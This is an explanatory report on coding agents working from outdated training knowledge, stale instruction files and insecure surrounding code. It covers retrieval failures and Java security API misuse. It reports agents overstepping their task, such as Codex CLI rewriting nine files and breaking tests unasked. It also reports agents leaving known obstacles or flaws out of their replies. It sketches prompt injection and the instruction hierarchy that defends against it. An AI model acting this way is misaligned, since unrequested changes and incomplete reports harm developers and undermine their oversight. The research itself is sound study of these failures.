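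There may be many such warnings. Jallow and Bugiel counted almost 4 million security-related comments on 3.1 million posts, and only about 3% of those posts also had an edit whose description mentioned security. Their keyword-based method may produce many false positives, and some edits have no description, so the real gap between warnings and fixes is uncertain. Still, a search tool that returns only the accepted answer would omit these warnings, including the one that eventually led to the XML answer's correction.

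## Old library knowledge in language models

When a coding agent doesn't look anything up, it chooses functions, settings and library versions based on what the model learned in training. That knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the date of the newest text in the training data, so it doesn't include later changes to a library.

A model's training cutoff comes well before its release, because the developers still have to clean the data, train the model and test it. A speaker who has worked on Google's Gemini SDK (software development kit, a library through which programs use a service) puts the gap at six to twelve months in Conffab's talk summary *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*. Google had replaced its original 2023 Python SDK, but Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash kept writing code for it, using the names of models that no longer existed. People who asked these models how to use Gemini could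 therefore get a program that didn't work.

### Why models prefer older interfaces

Models also use old interfaces whose replacements appeared before the training cutoff. A model learns to write the code that its training data makes most likely. If a function was standard for eight years and its replacement came out six months before the cutoff, the data contains far more examples of the old function, few of them marked as outdated. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, note that training on a mixture of old and new code may not fully correct what a model has learned about the old. They cite an early measurement in which 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions were deprecated. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of how models learn new interfaces, includes some that came out before a model's stated cutoff but are still difficult for it.

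*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of this lag. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside every library they imported. Each model's median choice was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, the lag was about 16 months, so its typical library version was already nearly two years old when OpenAI released the model in March 2026. The figures of 9 and 31 months are less certain because the researchers got the cutoffs for those two models by asking the models themselves.

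### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Putting current documentation into the prompt makes a model more likely to use the new interface in its answer, but what it learned about the old one still influences the output. Researchers call this mismatch between the prompt and what the model learned a context-memory conflict.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real changes to eight Python libraries for data science and machine learning. The changes were all released after December 2023, and all 11 models tested had earlier training cutoffs. Of the changes, 128 modified an existing function, for example by altering its parameters, 97 added a new function, and 45 deprecated or removed a function that had a recommended replacement. For each change, the models had to write a short program demonstrating the updated function. One prompt contained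 only a description of the change, for example that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function and users should call NumPy's instead. Another also included the function's documentation, with its parameters and usage notes.

The *adoption rate* is the share of all programs that use the change at least partly, even if wrongly. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged adoption and matched human labels in 91.4% of 1,000 checked cases. The *executable rate* is the share of these adopting programs that ran without an error on the library version that introduced the change. The researchers left out the other programs because a program can ignore the change and still run. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran.

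| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

Documentation made the largest difference. In the last row, the prompt also included instructions to reason before writing the program, then check it against the documentation and correct it. Most of the further improvement came from the self-check. The executable rate rose by between seven and eight percentage points; the paper's figure of 11.33% is relative to the earlier rate. The self-check helped with modified and new functions but hardly at all with deprecated ones.

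Modified functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that adopted the change ran. Models often called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. This error accounted for 43.4% of the cases where they still failed to adopt a modification after the self-check. That is a bad sign for safeguards, because security settings are often parameters, like `verify` in the `requests` library. Documentation could also make results worse. The executable rate of GPT-4o mini, the best model overall, fell from 77.69% to 70.16% on modified functions when it received the documentation.

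Even with documentation and the self-check, 195 programs didn't adopt the change. In 42.1% of them the model ignored the specification, in 16.4% it used only the old interface, and in 12.3% it mixed old and new. When asked to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function, GPT-4o mini called the older `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Because `unique` still works, running the program doesn't show that the model used the wrong function.

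Another 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%. But 47.9% were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and similar slips. The executable rate therefore partly measures how well these models program in general. A comparison with unchanged functions would have separated general programming skill from the ability to handle the change, but the study didn't include one.

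The models were also old when the study appeared in April 2026. They were GPT-4o mini, three CodeLlama models from 2023 and seven DeepSeek models, some of them very small. Their percentages are weak evidence about the agents developers use at the end of 2026.

### Newer models

Google has tested more recent models on its own SDKs. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 programming prompts and counted an answer as a failure if it used an old SDK. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. The researchers then gave the models a skill, which is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. The skill named the current SDKs and linked to the documentation, and the models also had a tool for downloading those pages. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini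 API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 96.6%. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less.

The newer models still defaulted to old interfaces, but they followed current instructions far more reliably than their predecessors. The test covers a single vendor's fast-changing product and checks only which SDK the code uses, so the 96.6% figure doesn't measure how many programs were correct. Google has since offered agents a documentation service for the same product. Nguyen (2026) explains in *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP* that agents can write outdated Gemini code because their training data has a cutoff.

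*SWE-Chain* (2026) had agents carry out a series of package upgrades and tested whether the upgraded software behaved correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, got 60.8% of the upgrade-related test behaviours right, and the average across agents was 44.8%. The agents could read the code and run commands, which makes the test more realistic than asking for a single program. However, the scores don't show how many failures came from outdated knowledge rather than other causes.

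Compilers can catch some of these mistakes while the model is still writing. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) describe a program that fills gaps in unfinished Rust code with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it. The model then gets the compiler's error message before it builds more code on the mistake. They tested seven models on translating C into Rust and on writing code for recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, early feedback left fewer compilation errors than checking only finished files.

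Most of these benchmarks reward code that compiles, runs or passes functional tests, which insecure code can also do. A compiler will reject a call to a missing function, but it will accept a weak setting of the right type. A program that protects passwords with 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2, or connects to a server with certificate checking turned off, can therefore count as a success. None of the libraries that Ashik and colleagues chose is mainly for security, so their results don't measure how often models set up safeguards correctly.

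### Library versions with known vulnerabilities

Code can run successfully with a vulnerable library version, so Wang and colleagues checked the versions chosen by their ten models against a public database of vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the flaws (72% to 91%) had been public before the model's cutoff, so the training data could have contained warnings about them.

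For `requests`, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, a release from May 2023. In this version, if a program's first connection to a server in a session skips certificate checking, later connections to that server also skip it, even if the program has turned checking back on. The maintainers fixed this flaw a year later in version 2.32.0. A program with the older version still installs and runs normally.

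Many of the old versions that the models chose wouldn't install on Python 3.12, often because they needed a module that Python's maintainers had removed. About 11% of the library references had a version number or package name that the researchers couldn't match to any published release. An agent would get an error in either case and have to choose again.

The headline range overstates the effect of the models' memory because the researchers selected only tasks that involve libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. A recorded vulnerability also doesn't mean the program uses the affected part of the library, and the paper calls its measure an upper bound on what attackers could exploit.

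Another problem is that the researchers assumed the latest release as of February 2026 whenever a model named no version. The paper lists Django 6.0.1 as the vulnerable version that models chose most often, with 400 cases across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of the models, so most of these cases must come from the researchers' assumption.

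This matters less for GPT-5.4, which named a version for 95% of libraries when asked to write it beside the import. In that test, a known vulnerability affected 46.2% of its tasks. When asked for a separate list of required libraries, it named a version only 6.45% of the time, so the researchers mostly assumed the latest release. Known vulnerabilities still affected 28.1% of tasks. The difference of about 18 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much its old versions added to the risk.

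Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference. The share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving them a list of suitable versions worked much better, reducing the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The models could use current version information when it was supplied, even though they couldn't reliably recall it. Wang and colleagues didn't test agents, which can query a package manager for the latest release or run a vulnerability scanner. Agents only run these checks if the model or the harness initiates them.

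### Retrieving current documentation

Another approach is to edit the model's weights. Lin and colleagues tested ten methods for making a model write a newer function in place of a deprecated one. The best existing method also changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts, but they reduced this problem by editing only some of the layers. The three models they tested had at most 3 billion parameters each. Developers who use a commercial model through an API generally can't edit its weights.

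The usual remedy is retrieval, which lets the model use text written after its training cutoff. A typical system divides documentation into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt.

Google offers such a system for its own documentation, the Developer Knowledge API. *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server* (Kuras, 2026) presents it as an alternative to outdated training data and fragile web scraping. It has been generally available since April 2026, according to Google's release notes. Coding agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to outside tools and data. An agent first searches for relevant passages and can then fetch the full page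 containing a passage (Google, *Connect to the Developer Knowledge MCP server*). It can also request an answer that another model writes from the documentation.

Google aims to update the index within 48 hours of a page's publication. This solves the problem of an old index only for Google's public documentation. An agent that needs a company's internal wiki, like the one in Amazon's outage, has to find another source.

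### Where retrieval fails

A search can find the right page for the wrong version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the limit, so similarity alone can't identify the current one.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in software manuals. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, added a `bias` parameter to one of its components in version 2.1. For a question about this parameter in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because all the later pages describe the parameter and the 2.0 page doesn't. The model therefore received documentation for a setting that version 2.0 didn't have.

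Their remedy is to label each passage with its version, work out which version the question concerns, and search only that version's passages. They also compare successive versions in advance, since a fact such as "this option first appeared in 3.13" may not be written on any page. On 869 questions about software documentation, ordinary retrieval answered 34% to 58% correctly, depending on the model, and the full system answered 84% to 94% correctly. With GPT-5.4 mini, a simple version filter reached 85.5%, compared with 40.5% for ordinary retrieval. Most of the questions were designed to depend on the version, so ordinary retrieval probably does better than this in everyday use.

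Security fixes are harder to handle because maintainers often add them to several older release lines after newer versions have come out. Stuhlmann and colleagues arrange all versions in a single sequence and didn't test their system on branching histories. They also warn that it may miss changes the text doesn't make clear, such as the security implications of a new default.

Searching also doesn't help if the official page is wrong. The Developer Knowledge API covered the Firebase website when Google opened the API for preview in February 2026, but at the end of that month the Firebase security checklist still gave its outdated advice about API keys. An agent that retrieved the checklist through the API would have received that advice.

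The corrected checklist could still mislead an agent that reads only part of it. To save tokens (the units of text that models process), Google recommends that agents read short passages first and fetch the full page only when they need more context. This is sensible for finding a function's name, but an agent that reads the heading saying Firebase keys are not secret, without the exception below it, may not detect that it needs more context.

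The retrieved text may also be irrelevant to the code the model writes. Wang and colleagues added 20 retrieved function signatures per library to their list of suitable versions. The share of programs that passed their tests rose for four of the ten models, by less than two percentage points, and fell for the other six. The researchers searched using the task description, which states what the program should do but not which functions it will call.

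Finally, the model may ignore the document, as in the experiments by Ashik and colleagues, or never retrieve it. If an old function is familiar and still works, little prompts the model to search. A skill or instruction file can direct the model to check the documentation first, but these files also need maintenance. Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update Google's skill by hand, and that old copies left in their projects could eventually do more harm than good.

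## What agents do when an instruction file contradicts the code

An agent working with an outdated instruction file usually also reads some of the current code, and has to choose which to follow. Suppose a project's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Use print() for progress messages", but the developers have since switched every module to Python's `logging` library. An agent adding a module can follow the line or imitate the existing modules. In experiments published in 2026, agents mostly followed the line, often after noticing that it conflicted with the code.

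### How the file and the code reach the model

A harness divides the prompt into messages and labels each one with its source. The system message comes from the agent's maker, user messages normally contain a person's requests, and tool messages contain the results of commands and file reads. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt. Claude Code's introduction to the file, which Xu and Wu quote, includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, but without the emphatic wording.

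The code enters the model's context only when the model opens a file, and it arrives as a tool message, the same type used for web pages and error logs.

Anthropic warns in its manual that Claude may not comply strictly with CLAUDE.md, but agents follow the file more closely than a reader of this warning alone might expect.

### Why models rank instructions above tool output

The instruction hierarchy is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides commands in text that a model will read. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI describe an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains a command to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a model that gives all text the same weight may obey. The researchers compare giving all text the same weight to letting every program have full control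 of a computer. They propose ranking system messages above user messages and putting tool output last.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow higher-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. In the generated training conversations, a low-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the low-ranked one. It also learned to ignore all instructions in web pages, whether or not they were harmful. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including types left out of the training, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

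OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, keeps this ordering and gives tool messages no authority of their own. A user can give them authority, for instance by telling the agent to follow a particular web page. Otherwise, a source code comment such as "never skip this check" ranks below a line in AGENTS.md that nobody has looked at for a year.

Ranking instructions by source makes sense for commands, but an instruction file also contains facts about the project, and a high rank doesn't make a false statement true. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the ranking as a way to settle conflicts between instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. Code that uses `logging` is evidence about the project, not an instruction. The *Model Spec* allows for such evidence, because an instruction no longer applies if the model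 suspects that it is mistaken, and the model should ask before taking costly actions based on it. An agent that closely followed this document would question an outdated line.

### Experiments with coding conventions

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to measure whether the instruction file or the code prevails when they conflict. Each project had working modules, tests and an instruction file that prescribed a different convention from the one the code consistently used. There were 16 kinds of convention, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal an error. For each kind, the code and the file swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's own preference, such as for `logging`, could not favour the file or the code overall.

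The agents received only a request for a new feature. The feature required four or five of these choices, and the request didn't mention conventions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project four times, twice with a remedy and twice without, for 320 runs in total.

Without the remedy, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it correctly listed the conventions used in four existing modules and added that they "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong rather than the file.

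Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project, AGENTS.md specified plain strings where the code used an enumeration (a fixed set of named values). Codex CLI replaced the enumeration, which broke the project's original tests because they imported it. In the other 60 runs, Codex CLI followed the file without comment.

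Following the file was not necessarily a mistake, because the feature requests did not indicate whether the file or the code was older. A team that plans to replace `logging` with `print()` might write "Use print()" in the file before changing the code. Some of the dependency rules in Ghimire and Damian's study described planned changes of this kind. An agent that follows the file and reports the conflict, as Claude Code did, at least gives the developer a chance to object.

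Rewriting nine files that nobody asked the agent to touch is much harder to justify. It also goes against the *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI tells its models to minimize side effects, although the company says its released models don't yet fully match the document.

### One sentence that puts the code first

The remedy was a sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. Agents were told to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, all tests passed, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Codex CLI had almost never mentioned the conflicts before, but it was evidently able to find them.

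Xu and Wu attribute both results to the instruction hierarchy, because the outdated line and the added sentence both reach the model as instructions. Both harnesses put the user's file before the project's file in the same message, so a preference for the most recent instruction can't explain why the added sentence prevailed. But Xu and Wu didn't vary how the outdated line reached the model, for example by putting it in an ordinary file. Agents may also follow an instruction file over the code because an explicit sentence is easier to apply than a pattern they have to infer from several modules.

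*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a project with an ordinary file, STYLE.md, that listed ten rules. The project's existing modules broke either four of the rules or all ten. In 39 trials with two harnesses, agents followed the document on every contested decision. They did so even when the researchers reversed the sources, so that the document prescribed the worse practice and the code showed the better one. Agents then calculated money with floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, and recorded times without a time zone. The models would probably not have made all of these choices without the document.

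The tasks included an instruction to reread the standard, so its text presumably reached the model as tool output, just like the code. If so, message type alone can't explain why the model followed the standard over the code. The instruction to reread the standard may have given it authority, as the *Model Spec* allows, or explicit wording may matter more than a message's rank. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. Moving an outdated rule from CLAUDE.md to a separate document that agents must consult probably doesn't make them less likely to follow it.

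They also tested whether a wrong document is worse than none, with ten trials in each of three conditions and 3,385 decisions in total. Agents always wrote the better form when the document agreed with the code. Without a document, they wrote it in 33% of decisions, even though the existing code demonstrated it. They never wrote it when the document prescribed the worse form.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. Their figures support correcting it even more strongly, since the share of good decisions was 33% with no document and 100% with a correct one. The 33% also suggests that existing code is a weak guide on its own, at least for these ten conventions, which the researchers chose because a document and code could disagree about them.

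### Experiments with real outdated lines

Xu and Wu and Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the conflicting text themselves, so it had never been correct. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, instead searched public projects for lines that had once been right. They studied three, each containing a path that was no longer valid because developers had moved the code:

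- In pyflow, a Python tool for analysing programs, the line gave a command for running a group of tests.
- In aghub, a Rust program, it gave the folder for the code of a new component.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it gave the file that contained a particular interface.

Developers had edited each of these instruction files at least twice after the move without correcting the line.

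The researchers prepared 22 tasks, mostly small bugs they had planted, and had Claude Code work on them with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. They tested each task with the outdated line, a corrected line and no line, for 732 runs in total. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

| Line in the instruction file | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
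| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Folder for a new component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of an interface (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used the old path when the task led them to it. Fixing a bug in pyflow ends with running the tests, so nearly every agent tried the documented command. In aghub, agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the tasks in cog required the file named in the outdated line.

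Deleting the line from aghub's file didn't fully solve the problem, because in 20 runs agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Correcting the line prevented every use of the old path. In pyflow, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests when the file had no test command, so it needed about as many tool calls as with the outdated command.

In the pyflow runs, a failed check could also look like a success. The old test folder no longer existed, so the testing tool found no tests and ended with an error code. But agents had piped the output through a command such as `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. By default, the shell reports only whether the last command succeeded. Since `tail` had succeeded, Claude Code didn't flag an error. Sonnet's first check of the bug fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, compared with none of its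 40 runs with the corrected command.

The output still contained a message that no tests had run, and Sonnet then ran the tests properly and fixed the bug in all 40 runs. Haiku's own command often hid this error message, but Haiku still fixed the bug in 39 of 40 runs. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run because of the outdated line. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this difference exploratory because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

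In safety terms, the check failed open. A security scan could fail in the same way, with worse consequences. If an instruction file tells agents to scan a folder whose contents have moved, the scanner might search an empty folder and report no problems. The agent would then get no message prompting it to try again, and the finished program would work normally.

No agent corrected the instruction file. In 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent mentioned the problem in its final reply, but without suggesting that the line be corrected. The agents had only been asked to fix a bug, so it was reasonable for them to leave other files alone. But the harness loads the same line in the next session, and later agents work around the error without leaving any trace of it in the project. This may explain Ghimire and Damian's finding that paths not corrected when the code moves often stay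 wrong.

### Why the results differ

Xu and Wu designed every task so that the agent had to choose between the file and the code several times. Their 90.1% figure therefore measures what agents do in a conflict, not how often conflicts arise. In the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents could finish some tasks without the outdated line, and in cog they always did. Outdated lines are fairly common, but the harm they do in ordinary work also depends on how often tasks lead agents to them.

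A missing folder eventually stops the agent from getting what it needs, and agents reached the right location in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, usually within a few calls. But a call to `print` works even if the rest of the project uses `logging`, so the agent has no reason to try again and the outdated choice remains in the finished code.

Whether an agent tells the user about a conflict also varies, even with the same model and harness. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs in Xu and Wu's experiment, but the outdated test folder in only 17 of 40 runs in pyflow. All 17 were among the 20 runs in which the bug report named the faulty function. In those runs, Sonnet usually encountered the bad command while checking its fix. When it encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, it never mentioned the folder in its final reply. Sonnet may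 leave out obstacles it has already overcome by the time it writes the reply.

In a related test, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every file containing a value that the task required, and found large differences between models. Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it could not proceed. GPT-5, running in Codex CLI, never reported this and produced wrong code each time. An agent's reply that mentions no conflict is therefore weak evidence that the instruction file is correct.

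The conflicts in these experiments concerned conventions, paths and commands, not security controls. A weak security setting is more like a wrong convention than a missing folder, because the program still runs, so the results for conventions are probably the better guide. But models might be more careful with safeguards. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, which suggests that the subject can affect whether an agent follows the file.

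### When the code lacks the safeguard

In all of Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was outdated, so following the code was correct by design. With a safeguard, the code may be wrong instead. Suppose an instruction file requires the program to check that a user owns a record before returning it, but several older functions skip the check. An agent told to follow the existing code when the two disagree would also leave the check out of any new function it writes.

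The remedy offers some protection here, because its second half tells the agent to report every inconsistency. The developer would at least learn that the file requires a check the code lacks. But somebody has to read the reply and act on it before the new function goes into use.

Agents copy insecure code even without being told to follow it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two settings. In the first, agents had to write a small web application in a folder next to several finished ones. The 96 tasks were based on 24 applications in four programming languages. The finished applications were unrelated to the new one, and the researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each. They tested whether the new application worked and withstood a set of attacks.

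Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models, compared with an otherwise empty project. Secure neighbouring code increased it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points between the two conditions. The effect was small and inconsistent when the neighbouring code had types of flaws that could not occur in the new application. This suggests that agents copied particular patterns rather than simply becoming less careful around bad code.

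The second setting used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and asked an agent to write the missing code from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. They tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

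Agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. Across five models, the share of secure implementations fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell the most, from 91% to 42%. The five models, which also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are close to the state of the art in late 2026.

The gap was probably larger than in the web applications because the agents needed the surrounding code to complete the task. This may also explain why they copied existing code so readily here, whereas agents in the test by Mohammadi and colleagues often ignored the better conventions in the existing code. But Sun and colleagues selected tasks for which the project contained similar code to copy, so the 35.4 points apply to those cases. The effect may be much smaller where there is no similar code nearby.

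When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to follow the project's structure and code style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened for every model, to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code, or a general reminder to follow good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, agents benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow that code's style. With the warning, the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without becoming better at telling good examples from bad ones.

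This result is a reason for caution about Xu and Wu's remedy, although nobody has tested it on insecure code. An instruction to follow a project's style always applies, whereas their sentence, which tells agents to follow the code, applies only when documentation and code disagree. It doesn't change the agent's behaviour if the documentation doesn't mention a safeguard, but if the documentation requires a safeguard that the code lacks, it tells the agent to follow the faulty code.

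Xu and Wu also suggest that makers of agents put the rule in the system prompt, where it would reach every user. Without an exception for safeguards, this would spread the risk to people who never chose the rule. One possible exception is for agents to follow the stricter source and report the difference. This could also go wrong, because outdated advice is sometimes stricter, as with forced password changes.

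A separate review may be more useful. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents that had written vulnerable C or C++ code whether the code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate conversation branch, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. The comparison between the secure and insecure versions supports this explanation, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

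When asked to review the code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, but they had rarely warned the user about it in their original replies. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did. The models could therefore often recognise the flaw but didn't use this ability while writing the code. The researchers requested reviews only of code they already knew to be vulnerable, so the 69.9% measures recall, and the reviews' precision is unknown. If the agents report flaws as often in sound code, developers may soon stop reading the reviews.

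### Rules and descriptions

Agents would do better to consider what kind of statement the file contains than to always prefer the file or the code. Xu and Wu distinguish rules, which tell the agent what to do, from descriptions, which state how the code is. A description is wrong if the code contradicts it, but when the code contradicts a rule, somebody may have broken the rule.

Suppose a web service gives each user who logs in a token, a signed string that the browser sends with every later request. The project's AGENTS.md contains two lines about tokens:

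- "Validate every token before handling a request."
- "Tokens are validated in `auth/session.py`."

The first line is a rule and the second is a description. A developer asks an agent to add a function that lets users download their invoices.

Before writing a new function, the agent looks at two similar ones and finds that neither validates tokens, although the instruction file requires it. The agent should still make the new function validate the token, and should tell the developer that the other two have a security hole. If it follows the existing code instead, anyone who can reach the service may be able to download invoices.

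The agent then needs to know how to validate a token. The team moved the check to `gateway/verify.py` some months ago, and the function left in `auth/session.py` only reads the user's name from the token. An agent that trusts the instruction file calls the old function, gets a name back and treats the token as valid. An attacker can then make up a token containing somebody else's name and download that person's invoices. The tests still pass because they use genuine tokens. Here the agent should follow the code. It should open `auth/session.py`, see that the function doesn't check the signature and search for the one that does.

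To get both decisions right, an agent has to recognise which line is a rule and which is a description. If it always follows the file, it gets the second decision wrong, and if it always follows the code, it gets the first one wrong.

The grammar of a sentence often doesn't show whether it is a rule or a description. "Use print() for progress messages" is a command, but as Xu and Wu point out, it may only record what the code looked like when somebody wrote the line. "All requests carry a validated token" reads as a description, but the team may well mean it as a requirement. It helps to ask what the team would change if it noticed the contradiction, since it would correct the sentence if it was a description and the code if it was a rule. An agent can't always work this out from the file, but a team can make it easier by stating its security requirements separately from its notes on where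 things are.

Xu and Wu recommend training models to check descriptions against the code, but they did not test this. This check would not detect an outdated rule that the code still follows, such as one requiring 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2.

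## From outdated guidance to misused security APIs

An outdated rule such as "use 1,000 iterations" takes effect through a single argument in a function call. Security APIs have many such arguments and often accept weak values as readily as strong ones.

### Why a wrong call still runs

Suppose an agent has to encrypt invoices in a Java program and writes this:

```java
SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec("k3y-for-invoices".getBytes(), "AES");
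Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
```

The program can encrypt an invoice, decrypt it and get the same text back, but the code has two faults. The key is in the source, so anyone who obtains a copy of the program can read every invoice. The code also specifies the AES cipher without a mode, the setting that determines how the cipher handles messages longer than one 16-byte block. Java then defaults to ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks produce identical output, so someone who sees only the encrypted files can tell which invoices begin with the same text.

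To encrypt data securely, a programmer has to choose a sound algorithm and mode, generate a random key, store it outside the code, and give each message a fresh starting value. The order of calls can matter too. If a program calls `setSeed` on Java's SHA1PRNG random number generator before requesting the first number, the supplied value replaces the random seed, whereas a later call only adds to it. Some protections also depend on how the program uses a result. Java's `verify` method returns `false` for a forged signature but doesn't stop the program, so code that ignores the result accepts forgeries.

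Outdated guidance can get any of these decisions wrong, but so can an agent that has read nothing outdated at all.

### Misuse types in code from GPT-4

In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues collected 30 GPT-4 responses to each of 48 programming tasks in September 2023. The tasks covered 16 security functions in five APIs. Two are part of Java's standard library and handle cryptography and secure connections. The other three, all from Google, handle logging in with a Google account, unlocking an app with a fingerprint, and checking whether a phone has been tampered with. The prompts described what the program should do and didn't ask for secure code.

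Of the 1,440 responses, 1,057 contained a valid program, and 946 of those used the right API. The researchers checked for misuse by hand and with CryptoGuard, an automated checker, and found it in about 70% of the programs. For 23 tasks, every program they checked contained misuse. They sorted the mistakes into 20 types, most of which fall into four groups.

The first group consists of secret or random values that the program fixes in advance. GPT-4 wrote encryption keys and passwords into the code, and seeded random number generators with the current time, which an attacker can guess. It also used constant salts. A salt is a random value stored with each user's password so that an attacker has to crack each password separately. If all users share one salt, the attacker can hash each guess once and compare the result with every stored password.

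The second group consists of weak algorithms and settings. These include ECB mode, the broken hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, message authentication codes based on those functions, RSA keys of 512 or 1,024 bits (the recommended minimum is 2,048), and too few iterations when deriving a key from a password.

Programs in the third group don't properly verify the server's identity, which a secure connection depends on. In some programs, the method for checking the server's name always returned `true`, and most of the certificate checks were empty methods that accepted any certificate.

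The fourth group concerns OAuth, the protocol behind "Log in with Google" buttons. None of the programs included the `state` parameter, a random value that stops an attacker from inserting a forged login response into another user's session. All of them also omitted PKCE, an OAuth extension that makes a stolen login code useless to anyone except the program that requested it.

Misuse rates were about 3% for random numbers, 19% for hashing and 24% for asymmetric encryption, which uses a public and a private key. They were 100% for single-key encryption, key storage, and everything involving OAuth or fingerprints.

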